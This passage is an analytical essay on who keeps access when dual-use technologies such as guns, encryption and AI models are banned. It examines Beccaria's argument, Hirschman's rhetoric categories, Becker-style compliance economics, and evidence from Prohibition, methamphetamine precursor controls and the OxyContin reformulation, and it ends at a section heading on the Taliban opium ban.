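# Who keeps access when a dual-use technology is banned, and what past cases show about AI

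## The claim that bans bind only those who obey them

A dual-use technology is a good, a method or a body of knowledge with both lawful and seriously harmful uses. Examples include guns, strong encryption, software that finds security holes, and the more capable AI models. When a government proposes to ban such a technology, opponents often reply that law-abiding people will give it up while criminals and states go on using it. People have made this argument for more than 250 years, about one technology after another, in nearly the same words. It combines several factual claims that need separate evidence.

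### From Beccaria to AI

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria made the classic statement of this claim in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), where he criticized laws against carrying weapons for "disarming those only who are not disposed to commit the crime". He discussed these laws in a chapter on "false ideas of utility", the error of legislators who give up a thousand real advantages to avoid one imaginary or trifling inconvenience. Such a legislator, in his view, would take fire away from people because it burns and water because it drowns.

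He argues that a person willing to break the most sacred laws of humanity will hardly respect a minor and arbitrary one, so the law takes liberty from everyone except the murderer and puts innocent people under burdens that only the guilty should bear. He adds that attacking an unarmed person takes less courage than attacking an armed one, so the law leaves victims worse off and attackers better off, and encourages murder.

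Beccaria was writing about private citizens and their attackers, not states. He also assumed that these are laws "the violation of which is so easy". His argument needs this premise because someone willing to break the law must still be able to get a weapon. The premise hardly needed defending for a knife hidden under a coat, but it might for other technologies.

The short version of Beccaria's passage now in circulation, often under Thomas Jefferson's name, omits the question of who would respect such a law and keeps only the conclusions. *Laws that forbid the carrying of arms...(Spurious Quotation)*, published by Monticello, the museum at Jefferson's house, reproduces the Italian text that Jefferson copied into his commonplace book. That text lacks the clause about easy violation, which appears in the English translation of 1809. It also includes a sentence missing from the translation,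 in which Beccaria complains that these laws come from the shock of a few particular events and not from reasoned thought about the drawbacks and advantages of a general decree. He was asking for those drawbacks and advantages to be weighed, which most later users of the passage have not asked for.

Lawyers still cite him. Smith (2020), in *Enlightenment Thinker Cesare Beccaria and His Influence on the Founders*, argued that American courts should give his views weight in gun cases, since Jefferson, John Adams and James Madison all read him closely. (Smith belongs to a Second Amendment working group of the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association.)

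Most people know the argument as a slogan. Barry Popik's *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns*, a history of the phrase, gives as its earliest printed example a December 1967 column in a New York State newspaper that reported a call from someone who wanted to buy the bumper sticker. Within nine months the slogan had appeared on a poster against mandatory gun registration in New York and on cars in San Francisco, which had a new registration law. A 1985 Christian Science Monitor column, *If this bumper sticker were outlawed, would only outlaws own it?*, pointed out that registration outlaws nothing, and added that "only" is false in any case because the police would keep their guns.

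Some gun-rights writers also object that the state exempts itself from its own rules. Dave Kopel's *Bodin, Beccaria, and Bastiat* gives the example of a California assemblyman who always voted against gun owners but held a concealed-carry permit himself.

In the encryption debate, the focus shifted to the state. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, free of charge in 1991. He was responding to a clause in a Senate crime bill, non-binding even by his own account, that said makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could read messages when the law authorised it. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann wrote, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." An earlier wording, reproduced in Living Internet's *Pretty Good Privacy (PGP)*, goes on to list those who already had good cryptography: intelligence agencies, big arms and drug traffickers,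 defence contractors and oil companies. Ordinary people mostly did not. Zimmermann was therefore describing an inequality that existed before any ban, which he tried to remedy by giving PGP away.

The AI version of the claim is nearly as old. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay on machines more intelligent than people, argued that progress would continue even if every government feared it. Vinge wrote that each advance brings such a competitive advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". In this version, the one who ends up with the technology is a rival, which could be a company or a country, rather than an outlaw.

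Recent writers have returned to an argument closer to Beccaria's. In June 2026 the columnist Ivo Vegter, writing in the South African outlet Daily Friend, attacked American export controls on an Anthropic AI model. He argued that criminal syndicates and hostile intelligence services would never apply for a licence, while defenders need the model to find and fix the vulnerabilities that attackers look for. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* applied the gun argument directly to a campaign group's proposals to ban superintelligence and license advanced AI development.

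Both pieces make a concession. Vegter put the gap between the restricted model and its competitors at weeks and months. The *Shooting News Weekly* article allowed that regulation might slow or even stop AI development for a short time, because data centres are so large and use so much power that hiding one would be about as hard as hiding a large illegal gun factory. This returns to Beccaria's lost premise that the law is easy to violate, but leaves open how easy violation would be.

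### Four claims

Taken apart, the argument comes to this:

1. Lawful users lose something of value.
2. Criminals keep access.
3. States keep access, either because the law exempts them or because they evade it.
4. The restriction therefore does more harm than good.

A lawful user here means someone whose use harms nobody and who would obey a restriction. Claims 1 and 2 together describe unequal compliance, which means that lawful users tend to obey a restriction more fully than the people it targets. Some unequal compliance is almost inevitable under any rule, and the dispute is about how much there is.

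Claim 3 covers two different situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. When police keep weapons that citizens must give up, the legislature intended that, and whether it is a drawback depends on how far one trusts the police. Zimmermann did not trust the FBI with wiretaps, citing among other reasons its surveillance of Martin Luther King. When a foreign government obtains a technology that an export rule was supposed to deny it, the rule has failed.

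Claim 4 does not follow from the other three. The *Christian Science Monitor* column tried to show this by substituting murder into the argument. If murder is outlawed, only outlaws will be murderers, but nobody concludes that murder should be legal. This refutes the bumper sticker. It is less damaging to Beccaria's argument, which begins with the lawful users who lose something under a ban, because murder has no such users.

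A fuller answer needs a little bookkeeping. Let B be the harm that a restriction prevents by reducing misuse, C the value that lawful users lose, and D any additional harm they suffer because they can no longer defend themselves. The restriction does more harm than good if

C + D > B.

Claim 1 establishes that C is above zero, and Claims 2 and 3 establish that some misuse continues, but none of them establishes the size of B. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people would use a technology for serious harm if it were legal, and 60 would do so under a ban. Criminals would keep access, consistent with Claim 2, but the ban would still stop 40 people. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 40 would have done and on what everyone else gave up.

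The conclusion does follow if "keep access" means that no wrongdoer's access falls at all, because B is then zero and any loss to lawful users settles the matter. But people usually have evidence only for the much weaker claim that some criminals somewhere still have the technology. Conversely, a ban that shut out every criminal could still be a mistake if the lawful uses were valuable enough, so claim 4 can be true where claim 2 is false.

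### "It changes nothing" and "it makes things worse"

The economist Albert Hirschman catalogued objections of this kind in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), using a scheme from his *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988). The perversity thesis holds that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect, and the futility thesis holds that it will produce no real change. The jeopardy thesis grants that the reform may work but holds that it would do too much harm, typically by endangering some earlier achievement. Zimmermann's defence of private conversation is a jeopardy argument.

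Hirschman pointed out that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to maintain together, because a policy cannot both increase murder and leave it unchanged. He thought this was why different critics generally make them. In the gun debate, however, the same critics seem to make both. Cass Sunstein, reviewing a biography of Hirschman for The New York Review of Books in 2013, noted that opponents of gun control say both that restrictions will increase violence and that they will have essentially no effect.

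Beccaria had already used both the futility and perversity arguments in a single paragraph, and he can be read consistently. On this reading, the law is futile because it doesn't disarm murderers, and perverse because it disarms their victims and so raises the murder rate. A reviewer in Chronicles similarly doubted that the two theses exclude each other, at least for the welfare state. But this version of the argument is incompatible with the claim that the ban changes nothing. It holds only if the ban works quite well on the people who obey it and if their weapons had been deterring attacks. Researchers can try to measure both. They can also try to measure the different perverse effect that Vegter expects, which is that export bans will spur China to build its own models faster.

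The futility and perversity theses also lead to different policies. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, observed that futility is a much weaker reason for not acting than perversity. A government told that people are evading its rule may well tighten enforcement, but if critics are right that a rule backfires, tightening it would do more damage.

Labeling an argument does not refute it. Hirschman studied how people, mostly conservatives, argue against reforms, and he said in a footnote that progressives also use the perversity and futility arguments when they are out of power. Dunn thought that all three of Hirschman's theses are easy to misuse but may still carry extremely urgent warnings.

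### Bans, licences, export controls and providers' rules

"Outlawed" covers a range of measures, and which one a government picks has a large effect on who loses access.

A ban forbids making, holding or using something, usually with exemptions for the state. It can be narrow, like the 1967 California bill Snopes describes, which banned openly carrying loaded firearms in public but did not ban owning them. That bill is close to the kind of law Beccaria had in mind.

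A licence allows an activity only to people whom an authority has approved. The same machine can be licensed or banned. Cars are usually licensed to drivers, but the *Christian Science Monitor* column noted that a few small islands ban them outright. Under a licence, lawful users keep access after some paperwork and delay, and claim 1 becomes a question of how burdensome the paperwork is.

An export control requires permission to send goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. According to the biographical page *Philip Zimmermann*, PGP's author spent three years under criminal investigation because the US government held that the program's spread abroad had violated export restrictions on cryptographic software. Americans could use PGP within the United States throughout the investigation.

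Companies that run AI models on their own computers can also refuse particular requests or users without any law requiring it. According to Vegter, Anthropic offered the public Fable 5, a "declawed" version of its Mythos model. The US government then put export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably tell Americans from foreigners. If he is right, Americans lost access because of how the company chose to comply with a rule about foreigners.

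### What it means to keep access

Much of the popular evidence treats access as something people either have or lack. Kevin Kelly's essay *The Futility of Prohibition* is a good example and more careful than most. Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last thousand years and found about 40. Japan's shoguns kept guns out for a century, and Ming China did without exploration ships for three, but he found that prohibitions have grown shorter as technology has sped up. He concluded that they are "in effect postponements".

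The trend is weaker than it looks. Kelly plotted only prohibitions that had already ended, so one that began 30 years before he counted could have lasted 30 years at most. Recent bans would look short on such a chart even if bans were lasting as long as ever. He also conceded that how well bans work while they last is a much harder question. That is the question that matters here, and delay may be exactly what a government wants. Kelly noted that the Amish find delay useful enough. The *Shooting News Weekly* article, though hostile to AI bans, ends up treating the time available to prepare as what is at stake.

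A better test treats access as a matter of degree, along four dimensions:

- Price: what a buyer pays, including the cost of finding a seller.
- Delay: how long it takes to obtain the thing or build a replacement.
- Quality: whether the version still within reach does the job as well, and as dependably.
- Risk: the chance of arrest, fraud or exposure along the way.

A criminal still has access in one sense if he must pay five times the old price for an unreliable weapon, from a seller who may be a police officer. Some people in that position will go ahead anyway and others will not bother, and economists have formal models of who does which. The same four measures apply to states and to lawful users. Lawful users lose less where a good substitute is legal, and more where a licence takes a year.

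Measuring a rule's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. If a rival laboratory would have matched a restricted model within three months, the restriction delayed access by three months at most. If misuse was already falling before a ban, the ban may not have caused any further fall. A ban that holds misuse steady while it rises everywhere else has had an effect, even though the level of misuse has not changed. Seizures and smuggling convictions prove that some people got around a rule, but working out how many others it stopped requires an estimate of how many would have tried.

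## What economic theory predicts about who keeps access

Economists estimate how many people a rule will stop by asking what each of them would gain and lose by breaking it. In the simplest version, someone goes on using a banned good if

V > P + S + pF.

Here V is how much more the good is worth to that person than the best legal alternative, P is the price, S is the cost of finding a seller, p is the chance of conviction, and F is the punishment converted into money. The expected penalty is pF. Delay and poor quality lower V, so the calculation includes all four dimensions of access.

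The condition simplifies a model from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders in this model need no unusual motives and offend "because their benefits and costs differ" from other people's.

### Whom the penalty deters

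Suppose, for illustration, that a tool for finding security holes is worth 2,000 to each person who wants it. Under a ban, it costs 200 on the black market plus 100 in search costs, and the chance of conviction is 5%. A security researcher who would lose a career worth 200,000 faces an expected penalty of 10,000, so she stops using the tool. A fraudster for whom a conviction would cost 20,000 faces an expected penalty of 1,000, which brings his total cost to 1,300, so he keeps using it. An intelligence agency exempted by its government faces no expected penalty and pays only 300.

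According to Becker, F differs so much between people partly because a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to someone who could earn more outside. The fraudster also has no professional licence to lose, and if he already risks prison for fraud, a further charge may add little. Fines do not deter people much if they cannot pay them. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) uses the legal term "judgment proof" for illegal suppliers in that position.

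Lawful users are also less willing to break the law, a factor that Becker's model includes in a catch-all variable for influences other than conviction and punishment. Many researchers would give up the tool even if nobody enforced the ban, but fraudsters, like Beccaria's murderers, probably would not.

Criminals may still face a large expected penalty. Police watch known offenders more closely, which raises p, and courts often punish repeat offenders more harshly, which raises F. A fraudster who uses the tool every week also risks being caught each time.

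The form of the penalty also affects who complies. Becker noted a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters offenders more than severity does, and early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported it. In Becker's model, this pattern implies that offenders on balance like risk. If lawful users dislike risk, as seems likely, a harsh but rare punishment will deter them more than a mild and frequent one with the same expected punishment, while the mild and frequent one will deter offenders more. A government that sets long sentences but spends little on catching people therefore widens the gap in compliance between the two groups. Becker thought political pressure pushes governments towards this mix, because police and courts visibly cost money.

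For a foreign state, pF is close to zero, since no domestic court can imprison it and its own officials may be under orders to get the technology. Other governments can impose sanctions or retaliate, but whether they do depends more on politics than on any schedule of penalties. P and S still apply. A company that sells to the state can lose its licence or see its managers go to prison. If all the capable suppliers are in countries that enforce the rule, the state may have to search for a long time or build its own. A ban on use therefore has little effect on states, but a restriction on supply might affect them if it applies at a chokepoint, a step in supply that few actors control and that is hard to replace.

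Becker's main question was how much crime a society should tolerate. He wrote the total loss as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO,

where O is the number of offences. D is the harm they do minus the gain to offenders, C is the cost of catching and convicting people, and the last term is the social cost of the punishments (f is Becker's symbol for the punishment, and b is about zero for fines and above one for prison). The rule that minimises L will usually leave some offences, because preventing the last few costs more than they do in harm. So "criminals keep access" is true of well-designed laws as well as bad ones.

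Many offences under a ban on a dual-use good are harmless uses, and preventing them is a loss. Becker's main analysis leaves out this loss because it assumes that each additional offence adds to net harm.

### How enforcement raises prices

Penalties on sellers raise the price that buyers pay. *Risks and Prices* (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986) was the first systematic attempt to connect drug enforcement with drug prices. Dealers want to make money, so they charge for the risks they run, just as deep-sea divers earn more than builders because their work is more dangerous. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) describes enforcement as acting "almost like a tax". If police seize a third of all shipments, dealers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that customers use, and customers pay for the lost half-kilogram.

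The tax that a ban imposes can be heavy. Caulkins and Reuter note that a courier would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same journey. They attribute 24% of cocaine's retail price in 1990 to compensation for the risk of prison, 33% to compensation for the risk of violence, and 1% to the drug's wholesale price in Colombia.

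That breakdown matters for where a government should intervene. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the US border and $500,000 on the street, and better border enforcement raises the import price by half. In what Caulkins and Reuter call the additive model, dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, so the street price rises by 5%. In the multiplicative model, costs such as theft by employees rise with the value of the goods, so the street price also rises by half. Reuter and Kleiman used additive reasoning to conclude that the federal campaign against importers could have only modest effects on marijuana and cocaine prices. They thought enforcement against heroin had worked much better. Caulkins and Reuter consider it unsettled which model is right.

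The theory also fits its best-known case poorly, because cocaine became cheaper in the United States while sellers' risk of prison rose several-fold. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) accept that prohibition itself keeps prices far above those of a legal market, but they find little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices further.

When enforcement happens may matter more than how tough it is. A market needs a certain size before buyers can easily find sellers, so the same drug can settle at either a small, expensive market or a large, cheap one. Kleiman, Young and Caulkins similarly note that enforcement can aim to raise S, how hard it is to find a seller, by making open dealing impractical. Caulkins and Reuter expect enforcement to be better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking one. They give some examples of prevention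 but none of a mass market becoming small again, though they admit that emerging markets are hard to study.

All of this assumes that suppliers sell for money. *Limited Rationality and Supply Reduction* (2003) lists among the key points of Reuter and Kleiman's argument that people sell drugs mainly for income, not out of ideology. Philip Zimmermann, however, gave PGP away out of conviction. Anyone who had a copy could make another for almost nothing, so seizing a third of the copies would not have made the rest more expensive. A rule against freely shared software can do little by raising its price, so it has to make the software harder to find, reduce its quality or increase the risk to users. Raising prices works better for restricting goods that someone must manufacture and ship.

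### When buyers will pay almost anything

How far a higher price reduces use depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Becker and colleagues built their analysis on it. In their basic model sellers compete and make no excess profit, so everything that buyers spend goes on producing, smuggling and hiding the good. For small changes,

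change in total spending = (1 + e) × change in unit cost,

with both changes in percent and e, the elasticity, a negative number. If e lies between 0 and −1, tougher enforcement draws more resources into the illegal trade even as use falls.

If enforcement doubles the price and demand elasticity is −0.5, people buy about 29% less but spend about 41% more; at −1.5, they buy about 65% less and spend about 29% less. Estimates for drugs cluster around −0.5, although Becker and colleagues consider none of them reliable. At an elasticity of −0.5, a drug war is worth fighting only if drug use does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to users. This holds even if catching dealers costs the government nothing, because dealers waste resources on evading capture.

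They prefer a tax on legal sales. If the state punishes untaxed sellers hard enough, it can set a high tax that still lets legal firms undercut them, and consumption may fall further than under a ban. They assume that making a good illegal does not by itself reduce demand much, and they admit that the evidence on this is unclear. A tax also works poorly for a good with a few very dangerous users, because anyone who can pay can buy it. A licence would likewise give most customers a legal source and no reason to buy illegally, but it adds a check on who they are.

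A ban can have an advantage in enforcement. Becker and colleagues cite Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that quantity limits can be easier to enforce than taxes, because finding the good is likely to be evidence of the offence. With a licence or a tax, inspectors must also work out whether each item is legal. A large lawful trade also leaves room for diversion, the movement of a good from lawful trade to a forbidden user.

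Unequal compliance also affects sellers. When the United States banned alcohol, most lawful producers left the business, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Becker and colleagues argue that these firms were probably worse at making alcohol, since otherwise they would have dominated the legal industry. A ban may therefore make a good more expensive and lower its quality, while shifting its sale to people who are mainly skilled at avoiding the law.

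A single elasticity for the whole market doesn't show whether lawful or malicious users respond more, which is the most important question for dual-use goods. Theory does not settle this. A researcher with an adequate legal substitute will stop using the good before a blackmailer who has none, but a casual vandal may give up at the first obstacle while a patient who needs the good pays whatever it costs.

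### Substitution and the shift to stronger forms

Substitution means switching to another product, supplier or method after a government restricts the first. The case for a ban is stronger when lawful users can substitute and weaker when malicious users can. The harm a ban prevents is the harm malicious users would have done with the banned good minus the harm they do with the substitute. If the substitute is more dangerous, the ban may prevent no harm.

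Suppliers also replace one another. Caulkins and Reuter observe that when one country cuts its drug crops, farmers elsewhere grow more. Closing one source therefore achieves little unless other suppliers are slow to expand, as they are at a chokepoint.

A more specific claim is that bans push users towards stronger versions of the same good. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* credits Richard Cowan with the "Iron Law of Prohibition", the idea that more intense enforcement makes the prohibited substance more potent. One explanation, given in Econlib's *Nothing New Thing Under the Sun*, is that barriers to supply reward smugglers for packing more value into less volume, so spirits replace beer.

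Mises Wire's *Why the Drug War Makes Drugs More Potent* derives the shift to stronger drugs from the Alchian–Allen theorem. Under the theorem, adding the same fixed cost to two versions of a good makes the more expensive one cheaper relative to the other. Suppose a weak bottle holds one dose and costs 10, while a strong bottle holds two and costs 20, so a dose costs 10 either way. If the risk of smuggling adds 30 to each bottle, the weak one costs 40, or 40 a dose, and the strong one costs 50, or 25 a dose, which makes the strong one the better buy.

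These are libertarian advocates of legal markets, and they state the claim more strongly than the theorem supports. The theorem applies only if smuggling adds a cost to each bottle regardless of its strength. If the smuggler's costs rise in proportion to value, as in the multiplicative model, the bottles might cost 15 and 30, and a dose would still cost the same in both. The effect would also be weaker if courts set sentences by the number of doses. And a shift towards strong versions among the remaining users does not show whether total harm went up, because there may be fewer of them. Theory also can't settle whether purity rose under past bans, which has to be measured.

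For other dual-use goods, few people will bother with a weakened version if supplying it underground is as risky as supplying the full version.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people use a technology and 1% of them are malicious. Each of the 9,900 lawful users gets 1 unit of value from it. If a ban cuts lawful use by 80% and malicious use by 30%, lawful users lose 7,920 units of value and 30 malicious users stop. The ban does more good than harm only if each of those 30 would have done more than 7,920/30 = 264 units of harm.

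A licence that cuts lawful use by 10% and malicious use by 25% loses 990 units of lawful benefit and stops 25 malicious users. It breaks even if each of those users would have caused about 40 units of harm.

Now suppose that 495 of the lawful users are defenders, each of whom also prevents 10 units of harm. The ban removes 80% of them, so 3,960 more units of harm occur. In the notation used earlier, C is 7,920 and D is 3,960, and the ban's threshold rises to (7,920 + 3,960)/30 = 396.

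| | Ban | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful users who stop | 7,920 | 990 |
| Malicious users who stop | 30 | 25 |
| Break-even harm per malicious user | 264 | about 40 |
| Break-even harm, counting defenders | 396 | about 59 |

A government that could adopt the licence should compare the ban with the licence, not with doing nothing. Moving from the licence to the ban stops 5 more malicious users but also 6,930 more lawful ones, so it is worthwhile only if each malicious user does more than 1,386 units of harm (2,079 if the defenders are included). This comparison leaves out the cost of running either system, which could be substantial for a licence.

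In this example, the slogan about outlaws is true only by definition. The ban makes outlaws of all 2,050 people who still use the technology, but 1,980 of them are otherwise harmless. The malicious share of users rises from 1% to about 3.4%, even though the number of malicious users falls by 30, to 70.

### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose an ordinary malicious user does 100 units of harm. The ban then prevents 3,000 units of harm but causes a loss of 7,920, so it is a mistake. Now suppose each malicious user also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that does a million units of harm, roughly a hundred times what all the lawful users gain from the technology. Expected harm per malicious user rises from 100 to 1,100, and the ban is easily justified, with or without the defenders. A chance of about 1 in 6,100 would be enough to bring expected harm to the threshold of 264.

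The licence is still better when expected harm is 1,100, because a ban is better only above 1,386. If the chance doubles to one in 500, expected harm rises to 2,100 and the ban is better.

So a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well can decide whether the ban is worthwhile. The reversal is also doubtful because it treats the 30 people who stop as typical of the 100. Under the compliance condition, the people who carry on have a high V and a low pF, and someone planning a disaster may well have both. If all the catastrophic risk comes from a few determined people who ignore the ban, the ban prevents only ordinary harm and remains a mistake. But it may stop the people who pose that risk if they are careless amateurs.

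Defenders might prevent disasters too. The ban removes about 13 defenders for every malicious user it stops, so it raises the overall risk unless a malicious user is more than about 13 times as likely to cause a disaster as a defender is to prevent one.

Finally, the ban leaves most of the danger in place. If each malicious user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, 100 of them have about a 9.5% chance of causing at least one, and the 70 who remain after the ban have about a 6.8% chance. That reduction may well justify the ban, but society would still need to prepare for a disaster.

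### What only observation can supply

The ban's threshold, before counting defenders, comes from a short formula:

break-even harm = v × (1 − m)/m × a/b.

Here m is the malicious share of users, a and b are the fractions of lawful and malicious use that the rule stops, and v is the value of a lawful use. In the example, this gives 1 × 99 × 80/30 = 264. There are theoretical reasons to expect a ban to stop a larger fraction of lawful use than of malicious use, but none of the four numbers comes from theory.

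The threshold is especially sensitive to the malicious share. With the same 80% and 30% cuts, it is 24 if one user in ten is malicious and 2,664 if one in a thousand is. The malicious share is also hard to measure, because malicious users hide and lawful ones often have no reason to register. Surveys of offenders can help estimate b, since they show where offenders get their goods and what they pay. Lawful users can report delays and abandoned work, which helps estimate a and v, though they have an incentive to exaggerate. Estimating the harm per malicious user and the harm that defenders prevent requires records of misuse, and for catastrophes there may be none. Researchers also need to know which malicious users gave up, because they may be the ones who would have done little harm.

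## Before-and-after studies of bans on alcohol, drugs and handguns

Researchers can estimate b, the fraction of harmful use that a rule stops, by comparing how much people used a good before and after a government restricted it. Better studies also include data on the earlier trend, or on places that the rule affected less.

Most of the well-studied cases involve alcohol and drugs, which lawmakers wanted almost everyone to stop using. These cases are good evidence on how much a restriction can reduce access and for how long, but poor evidence on whether lawful users comply more than malicious ones.

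### Alcohol under US Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Illegal sales were not recorded, so economists have to infer drinking from its consequences. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime, assuming that heavy drinking leads to death or arrest at a fairly steady rate. They estimated that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years.

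So, if nothing else had changed, the ban stopped about 70% of drinking at first and 30–40% later. People drank about as much just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition, and consumption returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level only during the following decade. Perhaps the law was restraining hardly anyone by the end, and something else, such as the poverty of the Depression, was keeping drinking down. Or perhaps Prohibition had changed people's habits, which took time to change back.

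The main weakness is using deaths and arrests to estimate how much people drank. Deaths from cirrhosis fall quite soon after heavy drinkers stop, because their livers partly recover, but the disease takes years or decades to develop when people start drinking again. Cirrhosis figures could therefore make Prohibition look effective even after drinking had rebounded. Arrests for drunkenness also depend on how keen the police are to make them.

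Another difficulty is that a decline may begin before the ban. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) uses state death rates to compare dry states with wet ones in the same year, since some states went dry before the whole country did. State prohibitions had a minimal effect on cirrhosis, and part of the national decline came before 1920, possibly because of earlier federal measures against alcohol. Comparing the 1920s with the years before the First World War would include that earlier decline in Prohibition's apparent effect.

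Miron later became more sceptical that Prohibition had reduced drinking much. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron 1999) concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition might even have increased drinking. Miron suggested that drinkers may not respond much to price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much because illegal sellers avoid taxes and regulations. He found some support for the last explanation. If it is right, Prohibition raised the price of alcohol much less than drug enforcement raises the price of cocaine.

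Estimates of how much Prohibition reduced alcohol consumption in its later years range from about a third to zero. The evidence for a sharp early fall is stronger than for any lasting one, though it relies on the same indirect measures.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government closed two companies that supplied precursors, the chemicals that illegal laboratories need to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of the drug then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

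The price returned to its old level within about four months, but purity took about 18 months to come close to its own. For most of the time in between, buyers were paying the old price for a weaker drug, so anyone who looked only at prices would have concluded more than a year too soon that the market had recovered. The fall in purity also does not fit well with the "Iron Law of Prohibition", which predicts stronger drugs under tougher enforcement. That law may still describe how smugglers choose between products in the long run, but sellers who suddenly run short seem to sell weaker drugs.

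If use among arrestees is used to measure the quantity sold, and only the price changed, the elasticity of demand was roughly −0.7. The drug also became less pure, so buyers' response to price alone was probably weaker than that. The result is close to other estimates for drugs, which cluster around −0.5.

Methamphetamine use fell much more than crime did. Felony arrests for the drug halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of substantial reductions in property or violent crime. Much of the harm to other people therefore seems to have continued, so the harm prevented (B) was smaller than the fall in use suggests.

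The study relies on timing. A slow trend cannot easily explain a sudden tripling of the price, and several independent measures changed together. Still, this was a single event, and the arrest figures reflect police activity as well as drug use. Harold Pollack, discussing the study in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, remarked that actual evidence about the effects of enforcement against suppliers is rare.

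Dobkin and Nicosia thought this was "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. (The DEA is the US Drug Enforcement Administration.) They credited the highly concentrated market for ingredients, and doubted the success could be repeated for cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more dispersed. They were also disappointed that such a large disruption had only temporary effects. The security specialist Adam Shostack, who reprinted this passage in *It's hard to change a market*, took it as further proof that the war on drugs is futile. But hospital admissions had fallen by half, so the disruption was not futile in Hirschman's sense of producing no real change.

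Later restrictions on precursors achieved less. Some American states required a prescription for medicines containing a precursor. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the outcome with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mixture of other states used to estimate what would have happened without the law. The number of small laboratories fell, but they detected no change in the price of methamphetamine. They concluded that the laws were unlikely to affect use much, since production may move out of state. Their method can miss a small effect, and it works less well if production moves to the comparison states.

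*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* looked for breaks in the trends of arrests and non-fatal poisonings after new rules on precursors in the Czech Republic, where small producers dominated the market. Neither series improved as supporters of such rules would hope, but organised crime groups and foreign nationals became more involved in the trade. This fits the economists' prediction that prohibition favours sellers who are good at avoiding the law, although a trend in one country cannot prove that the regulation caused the change.

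### OxyContin and the move to heroin

Deaths from prescription opioid painkillers nearly quadrupled in the United States between 1999 and 2010. In August 2010 a new version of one of these painkillers, OxyContin, replaced the old one. The new pill was hard to crush or dissolve, which made it harder to snort or inject. Patients who swallowed it as prescribed could still get it, so the change was aimed almost entirely at misuse. This is nearly the opposite of the case Beccaria describes, in which the restriction falls on the innocent.

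Every state got the new pill at the same time, so there was no unaffected state to use for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states where misuse of OxyContin had been common with states where it had been rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people misused the old pill in one state and 1% in another, and that heroin deaths per 100,000 people then rose by 4 in the first and 2 in the second. A nationwide cause, such as cheaper heroin, should have raised deaths by similar amounts in both, so the difference is evidence that the new pill led people to switch to heroin.

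In the real data, heroin deaths rose most in the states with the highest initial misuse, and the gap opened immediately after the change. The working-paper version attributed "a substantial share" of the increase in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pill, and the published version went further, attributing the heroin epidemic largely to it. There was less evidence that total opioid deaths fell more in the states with more initial misuse. *Opioid Epidemic*, a summary from the health economics institute Penn LDI, reports that heroin deaths rose as OxyContin deaths fell, and that the two changes largely offset each other.

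A restriction can fail to reduce deaths even if most people stop misusing the drug. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a painkiller and 1% of them die each year, which is 10 deaths. A restriction persuades 600 to stop, but the other 400 switch to a street drug that kills 2.5% of its users a year, which is also 10 deaths. If the street drug kills 4%, deaths rise to 16, although the number of users has fallen by more than half. Alpert and colleagues suggest that some people moved to synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, which are even more dangerous.

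The design could mislead if something else affected the high-misuse states more at the same time. Doctors were already under pressure to prescribe fewer opioids. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, treats the fall in shipments and the new pill as separate possible causes of the shift to illegal drugs. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* reviews the evidence, calls the findings mixed, and cites research that places the switch to heroin before 2010, before most of the restrictions began.

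According to the same review, only a small proportion of people prescribed opioids seem to move on to heroin, but the risk is far higher among those who already misuse their pills. That makes substitution more plausible, because the people who lost access to a crushable pill were the ones most likely to look for something else. The new pill could also have kept some people from becoming dependent in the first place, a longer-term benefit that Alpert and colleagues' comparison would not capture. But overdose deaths kept rising in later years, so any such benefit was too small to reverse the national trend.

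### The Taliban's ban on opium poppy

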